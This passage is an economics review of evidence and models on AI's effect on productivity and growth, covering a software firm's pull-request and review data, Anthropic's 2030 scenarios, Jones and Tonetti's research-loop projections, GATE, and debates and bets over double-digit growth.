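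Producing more software does not necessarily lead people to use more of it. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But people did not spend more time in total on each month's new apps during the apps' first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find and try them. If people's attention is the limit, faster coding cannot remove it. These figures exclude software that companies write for themselves, which depends less on people's attention.

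### When reviewers cannot keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured both coding and review inside one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its goal after ten months, as monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. AI accounted for only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and with other developers' output in the same month. They estimated that AI had raised output by about 46 percent by April 2026. Other methods put the average effect since adoption between 14 and 42 percent. The effect was about 12 percent when a developer first adopted AI, and grew with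 use.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a reviewer's written comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. People did not become much faster at careful review. The company kept up by having AI do more of the reviewing and by approving more changes without comment. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to final approval.

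Whether the company removed a bottleneck or only lowered its standards depends on how good the AI reviews are. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But these measures would miss code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022. The gain was 12 percent in older projects, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This difference may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, did not benefit.

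The gains may have grown because developers learned to use the tools or because the tools improved, and He and colleagues could not separate the two. On GitHub, the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Demirer, Musolff and Yang take this as evidence that better models were the main cause. If they are right, estimates of AI's effect go out of date quickly.

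### Why estimates from conversations are so much larger

Researchers can also estimate productivity gains from records of what people ask AI to do. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate, based on conversations with Claude, that people do the work almost five times as fast with AI (a gain of 1.6 in natural logarithms). For their own scenarios, they assume initial gains of 35 to 57 percent in output per hour (0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms), based on field trials and leading firms.

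The two estimates can be consistent because they cover different amounts of work. Suppose AI makes part of a person's work five times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If that part originally took about a third of their working time, the overall gain is 0.30, and if it took 45 percent, the gain is 0.45. The five-step job at the start of this section also has a gain of 0.45, even though AI made two of its steps ten times faster.

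Conversations are also a selective sample, because people tend to bring AI the tasks they expect it to do well. Nobody did the same task without AI for comparison, so researchers must estimate how long it would have taken. A conversation log does not include the time people later spend checking the answer, correcting it or waiting for a colleague's approval. A trial that measures a worker's whole output accounts for that time.

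The lower range is a judgement, not an average of the trials. In natural logs, the gain in customer support is about 0.14, the 30 percent rise in software releases is 0.26, and the 46 percent gain at the software company is 0.38. While people still do the other steps, these figures are a better guide than 1.6 to what AI adds to output. The gap between these figures and 1.6 should narrow if AI takes over more of those steps.

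### Whole jobs, reorganised firms and the wider economy

People still did part of the work in all of these studies, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when AI does a whole job. In the five-step example, making four steps ten times faster raises output 3.6-fold, while making all five ten times faster raises it tenfold. A trial in which AI speeds up only two steps cannot measure that increase.

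High success rates can also exaggerate how close AI is to replacing a worker. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which studies the automation of reviews inside organisations, notes that success on routine cases does not show how costly the remaining cases are. Suppose an office handles 90 routine cases of ten minutes each and ten difficult ones of 90 minutes each. AI that does all the routine cases handles 90 percent of the caseload but saves only half of the working time. If people spend two minutes checking each routine case, the saving falls to 40 percent. The office may use the saved time to take on more cases, so the saving need not reduce employment.

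Most trials also give workers a new tool without changing the organisation around them. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave startups the same AI tools and training, and varied only what founders learned about reorganising production around AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues cite the results as evidence that technology raises productivity mainly when firms also change how they work. Trials in unchanged workplaces may therefore understate the long-run gain.

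A firm may also gain by taking business from others. If an app developer uses AI to win customers from a rival, comparing the two firms shows a large benefit even if total sales have not changed. Effects on employment are also hard to trace. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers, and their August 2026 update put the gap at 19 percent.

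Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Danish data. But the decline was not strongly linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That points to other causes, such as weaker demand, but does not rule out AI. Firms that adopt AI could take business from firms that don't, and comparing the two groups would then miss part of the effect on hiring.

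## Simulations and forecasts of growth with AI

To forecast growth, economists need several numbers that no workplace trial can measure, such as how many tasks AI will take over, how soon, and how quickly people can build the machines that run it. They use assumptions instead, and their results range from a case where AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade to one where the economy doubles every year at some point in the 2030s. Most of the models share a few basic components, so we can work out which assumptions cause the differences.

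### Adding up the savings

The simplest forecasts multiply the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the average saving on those costs. If firms use AI for tasks that make up 5 percent of all costs and save 14 percent on them, the economy can produce about 0.7 percent more with the same machines and workers. Acemoglu (2024) used this approach in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He projected that AI would raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*.

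Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in the same year. They questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and put the gain at 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. Over a decade that comes to about 7 percent, ten times Acemoglu's figure. Fairly moderate disagreements about the inputs can produce a tenfold gap because the inputs are multiplied together. If the number of tasks AI can do, the share of that work firms use it for, and the saving each time are all 2.2 times as large, the total gain is more than ten times as large.

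The task elasticity, σ, matters little in this dispute because it hardly affects the gain from small savings. Both estimates also describe a level effect, not a lasting change in the growth rate.

### How 15 percent growth can arise

Korinek and colleagues start from the same multiplication in their three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. Reach is the share of people's work that AI can affect, weighted by pay. Adoption is the share of that work for which people actually use AI. The gain per task is in natural logarithms, so 0.80 means that AI makes the work about 2.2 times as productive. Labour earned 60 percent of income before AI, so the rise in TFP is approximately

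0.6 × reach × adoption × gain per task.

In the extreme scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 14.4 percent. The exact solution is 13.4 percent.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI (reach × adoption) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per task (natural log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
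| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI also makes capital more profitable. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its work without a person, which moves the pay for that work from labour to capital and encourages people to invest. The extra capital raises GDP by roughly another 23 percent, while higher unemployment lowers it by about 4 percent.

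Growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario because AI spreads so quickly in its final years. The scenario's curves for reach and adoption imply that AI's share of the work people used to do without it is 1.4 percent in mid-2026, about 7 percent at the start of 2028, 17 percent at the start of 2029 and 30 percent at the start of 2030. As the share rises by 13 percentage points in 2029, TFP grows by 7.3 percent, and new capital supplies most of the remaining growth.

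All of these results are for σ = 0.5. Complementarity limits how far output can eventually rise, but in 2030 the economy is still far from that limit. We can check this with the earlier formula for tasks that become cheaper. AI affects 30 percent of labour's work, or 18 percent of all costs, and cuts the cost of that work by a factor of 2.2. Productivity then rises by 12 percent if σ is 0.3, 13 percent if it is 0.5 and 15 percent if it is 1.

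The speed-up would probably be temporary, because AI in these scenarios can only do cognitive work, which is 62 percent of all work. If AI stayed on the extreme scenario's curves after 2030, it would take on another 12 percent of work in 2030, 9 percent in 2031 and 5 percent in 2032, and growth would slow as the remaining cognitive work ran out. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because they leave out robots, which could take over physical work and keep growth high for longer.

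Research also plays only a small part. AI raises GDP, and a constant share of the extra output goes to research, but even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is 0.6 percent higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model can capture AI's effect on its own development only through the assumed gain per task. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, adds that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

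### Can people build the capital in time?

The supply of capital may be the least certain part of the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital. They chose this value by judgement and acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower one. They prefer the higher value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can build in a year or two and finance from all over the world.

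| Rise in capital per 1% rise in its rental price | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (the baseline) | +8.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

If capital expands slowly, GDP still rises by a fifth in the extreme scenario, but the average wage falls. Workers lose tasks to machines without gaining the cheap, plentiful equipment that would make their remaining work more valuable.

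Even the baseline requires a great deal of construction. In the model, capital without AI is worth about 3.5 years of output, so 56 percent more capital is worth nearly two years, or roughly $65 trillion. People would have to build most of it in 2028 and 2029, on top of ordinary investment. The $65 trillion is about half of everything the United States would produce between mid-2026 and 2030, so either foreigners would have to finance much of it or Americans would have to cut their consumption sharply. Growth of 15 percent by 2030 therefore looks much harder to achieve than multiplying reach, adoption and gain suggests. Slower construction would delay part of the rise in output, but the rise would still be large.

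### Who made the scenarios, and what the public expects

The scenarios come from the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic, which sells the AI models whose effects the scenarios describe. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to join Anthropic's economics team. Charles Jones is on leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force*, a notice from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford. Korinek and colleagues also used Claude as a research and writing assistant.

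A company that needs investors may benefit from forecasts of large economic effects. But the assumptions are public, and anyone can change them in the interactive version. Acemoglu and Moll were among the outside economists who commented on a draft, although Anthropic did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better seen as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress.

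In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. They asked what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save, then calculated growth by putting the answers into their model. They did not ask for growth forecasts directly. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ran from 3 to 10 percent.

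The wide range reflects basic disagreement about AI. About 30 percent of respondents expected it to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time. The respondents were members of the general public. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* reports that in Tom Cunningham's collection of specialist forecasts, economists are towards the low end and technologists towards the high end.

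### Jones and Tonetti's long-run projections

Jones and Tonetti look much further ahead and give research a central role. In their model, people spend part of output on research, and new ideas make machines better at every task. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to spend on research. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and run the model with two speeds of machine improvement.

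On the historical path, machines start out improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap Jones and Tonetti estimated for private business since 1950. In the March 2026 version, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. On the fast path, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth reaches 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

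The fast path begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual trend. Its dates are therefore best read as years since such an acceleration begins. Growth is near 10 percent after 20 years and explodes after almost 40.

### The measure of increasing returns

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the research loop in one number, Φ. On the historical path, 1 percent more ideas eventually raises output by about 2.85 percent, including the effect of extra capital, and research spending rises by the same percentage. Because ideas get harder to find, the extra spending adds only a third as much, or 0.95 percent, to the stock of ideas. Φ is therefore 0.95, so each round of the loop is slightly weaker than the one before.

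When Φ is below one, income per person eventually grows at a constant rate of

Φ·n/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, this gives 19 percent a year. The economy approaches that rate extremely slowly, which is why growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075. The 19 percent also depends on population growth continuing. If n were 0.33 percent, the growth rate of the labour force in the Anthropic scenarios, the long-run rate would be about 6 percent.

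On the fast path, Φ is 2.06, so each round of the loop is more than twice as strong as the last and growth explodes. In a simplified version of the model, income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)·g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. If g is 4.2 percent, this takes about 23 years. In the full simulation, it takes almost 40 years, because machines first have to take over the remaining human tasks.

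A value of 0.95 is too close to one to support a firm conclusion about the distant future. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula that connects Φ to the data,

Φ ≈ [h + x/(1 − σ)] / g_Y,

where h is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and g_Y is the initial growth of GDP. With h at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent and g_Y at 3 percent, Φ comes out at about one.

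| Change in the assumptions | Φ from the rough formula | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None (x = 1.7%, σ = 0.3) | 0.98 | Very fast but constant growth |
| Half the automation rate | 0.57 | 1.3% a year |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.3 | Explosive growth |

The automation rate comes from ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, and Jones and Tonetti chose h by introspection. Modest errors in either could change the result from explosive growth to ordinary growth, or the reverse.

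Output over the next few decades depends much less on σ than long-run growth does. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, with σ at 0.5, automation added 4 percent to output by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. In the March draft, with σ at 0.3, the gain by 2060 was 13 percent. The lower σ moved Φ from above one to below one, which removed the eventual explosion on the path where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, but it reduced output in 2060 by only about 5 percent.

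The numbers have changed again since March. Jones's slides from May give growth of 13.0 percent in 2040 on the fast path, up from 9.6, while the historical path is almost unchanged. Bayesian Investor reports a σ of 0.2 for a later version. Growth therefore rose without a higher σ, which suggests that other parts of the calibration changed too.

### Computing power and displaced workers in GATE

Jones and Tonetti, like the Anthropic team, treat all capital as one input. GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, treats computing power separately. Investment in chips and software increases computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model therefore calculates the pace of automation, although the result depends on an assumption about how much computing power AI needs for each task. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among the studies that highlight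 the possibility of explosive growth.

Workers in GATE can move to tasks that AI has not yet automated. In the earlier example, where AI becomes infinitely good at half of all labour and σ is 0.5, output rises by 50 percent if workers stay in their current tasks and doubles if they move. Over ten years, these gains would add about 4.1 and 7.2 percentage points a year to growth, respectively.

Korinek and colleagues assume that changing occupations is slow. In the extreme scenario, a displaced office worker searches for a job outside cognitive work only 4 percent as effectively as someone already in that part of the labour market, and 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030. If people could change occupations freely, their formula would put GDP about 43 percent above the path without AI, instead of 32 percent. A forecast that ignores the difficulty of changing occupations can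 therefore be much too high for the first few years, even if it is right about where the economy ends up.

The table puts the main models side by side.

| Model | σ | What AI or other machines take over | Role of research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Hardly matters | A small share of tasks in ten years | None in the calculation | TFP 0.71% higher after ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | Hardly matters | More tasks or larger savings | None in the calculation | TFP growth 0.7 points a year higher |
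| Korinek and colleagues | 0.5 | 4, 12 or 30% of people's work by 2030, all of it cognitive | Very small | GDP 1.6, 8.3 or 32% higher in 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical path | 0.3 | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | Speeds up automation | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast path | 0.3 | About 4% of remaining tasks a year at first | Speeds up automation | 9.6% growth in 2040, explosion before 2060 |
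| GATE | Below one | Depends on investment in computing power | Improves chips and software | Explosive growth possible |

### What double-digit growth would require

Many people in the AI industry expect faster growth than in any of these economists' central cases. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who mentions 30 percent and beyond in his essay *Situational Awareness*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100 percent a year.

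Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are improving explosively, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, while stressing that this is not a forecast. (Imas, too, works for an AI company, having recently joined Google, as Jewish World Review reports.) In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

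- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap, and little of their spending goes to things that still need human labour or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

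The five conditions are not independent, because AI that can do most research could probably also do a lot of other work. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would therefore be higher than the 17 percent expected if they were independent.

The list also seems too strict for a short burst of growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent even though AI does less than a third of people's work, none of it physical, and faster research adds almost nothing directly to output. The scenario needs enormous investment and very fast adoption, and Moll and Imas's doubts apply most to these two requirements. Their list is more convincing for double-digit growth that lasts, because the supply of cognitive work to automate would run out within a few years.

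### A $300,000 bet

Moll has also bet on this view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it will not. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough.

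At those odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of 15 percent growth is 20 percent. People who put the chance at 30 percent could sensibly bet on fast growth while thinking it will probably not happen. They might also want better odds than their beliefs alone would justify, because they would collect their winnings in a much richer economy, where extra money would matter less to them. The bet shows that informed people disagree enough to risk their own money, but it provides little evidence on whether growth of 5 or 10 percent is likely. The extreme scenario would only just meet the 15 percent condition.

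### Could innovation remove the bottlenecks sooner?

Critics of the slow projections mostly argue that past automation is a poor guide to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replied to Jones and Tonetti's January draft. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. Coey instead expects strong incentives to direct research at the bottleneck tasks, because better machines would be most valuable there.

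The incentive is real, but it also existed during the 70 years when, by Jones and Tonetti's estimates, the automation rate held fairly steady. So the argument needs a reason why research on the hardest tasks would now succeed more often, and AI that can learn many kinds of work might be one.

A small increase in the automation rate could make growth eventually explode without having much effect this century. By Jones and Tonetti's rough formula, Φ passes one when machines take over 1.75 percent of remaining tasks a year, barely more than the estimated 1.7 percent. At 2.5 percent, Φ is about 1.36, but with initial growth of 2 percent, the explosion is still about 140 years away in the simplified model. Directed research would have to more than double the pace of automation for growth to explode within a few decades.

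Coey also points out that the model has only one kind of idea, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. AI might also help scientists search through possibilities and combine earlier work, which would change the idea production function. These objections are stronger, because AI companies already use AI in their own research. A model with a separate loop for AI could produce much faster growth, as in the six-year simulation by Davidson and co-authors, although that simulation starts from fully automated software research.

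Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. Whether they bring explosive growth still depends on the range of tasks they can do. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building models that include them.

### Robots in 2030 or in the 2040s?

Bayesian Investor's simpler objection is that Jones and Tonetti expect robots far too late. It predicts that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. It interprets Jones and Tonetti's slow path as putting human-level general labour in the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference in timing. It also argues that the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters once the remaining bottlenecks are things like energy.

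That conclusion fits the task model, but the early date for robots is harder to defend. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and assumes the trend will also hold for physical work. It also argues that robot software can already learn about as well as people, so most of the remaining work is ordinary hardware engineering. But ordinary engineering can take a long time when a machine has to be cheap, safe and reliable. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 driverless-vehicle race organised by DARPA, an American defence research agency.

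Even if capable robots exist in 2030, people will still have to build enough of them. Suppose a million are at work that year and their number doubles annually. They would match the American workforce of 165 million in a little over seven years. On this view, very fast growth is possible before 2040, but a delay of a few years or a doubling time of two years would push most of it into the 2040s.

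### The assumptions behind the spread

AI Frontiers attributes the range of forecasts to different answers to three questions: whether the gaps in AI's abilities are temporary, how much institutions slow its use, and whether AI can automate innovation. The first two closely match reach and adoption in the Anthropic scenarios, where we can measure how much each matters.

From the modest to the extreme scenario, reach rises 2.5-fold, adoption threefold and the gain per task 2.7-fold. Together, these increases make the approximate productivity gain 20 times as large, and none of them accounts for most of the difference. Changing σ from 0.3 to 1 in the extreme scenario raises the productivity gain only from 12 to 15 percent. The supply of capital matters more than σ, since GDP rises by anywhere from 21 to 43 percent depending on it.

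Jones and Tonetti's projections lead to a similar conclusion over a longer period. Their two paths have the same σ and the same idea production function, but growth is 2.5 percent in 2075 on one and 9.6 percent in 2040 on the other because machines improve at different speeds. So for the next 10 to 20 years, most of the spread in projected growth comes from how quickly AI takes over work and how much it improves that work. σ becomes decisive later, if automation stalls while people still have essential tasks to do, or if the research loop is close to the point where growth explodes.

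Data on AI use could soon narrow the range of scenarios. The modest and extreme scenarios both start from an estimate that AI did 1.4 percent of people's work in mid-2026, but by the start of 2028 their curves imply about 2 percent and 7 percent, respectively.
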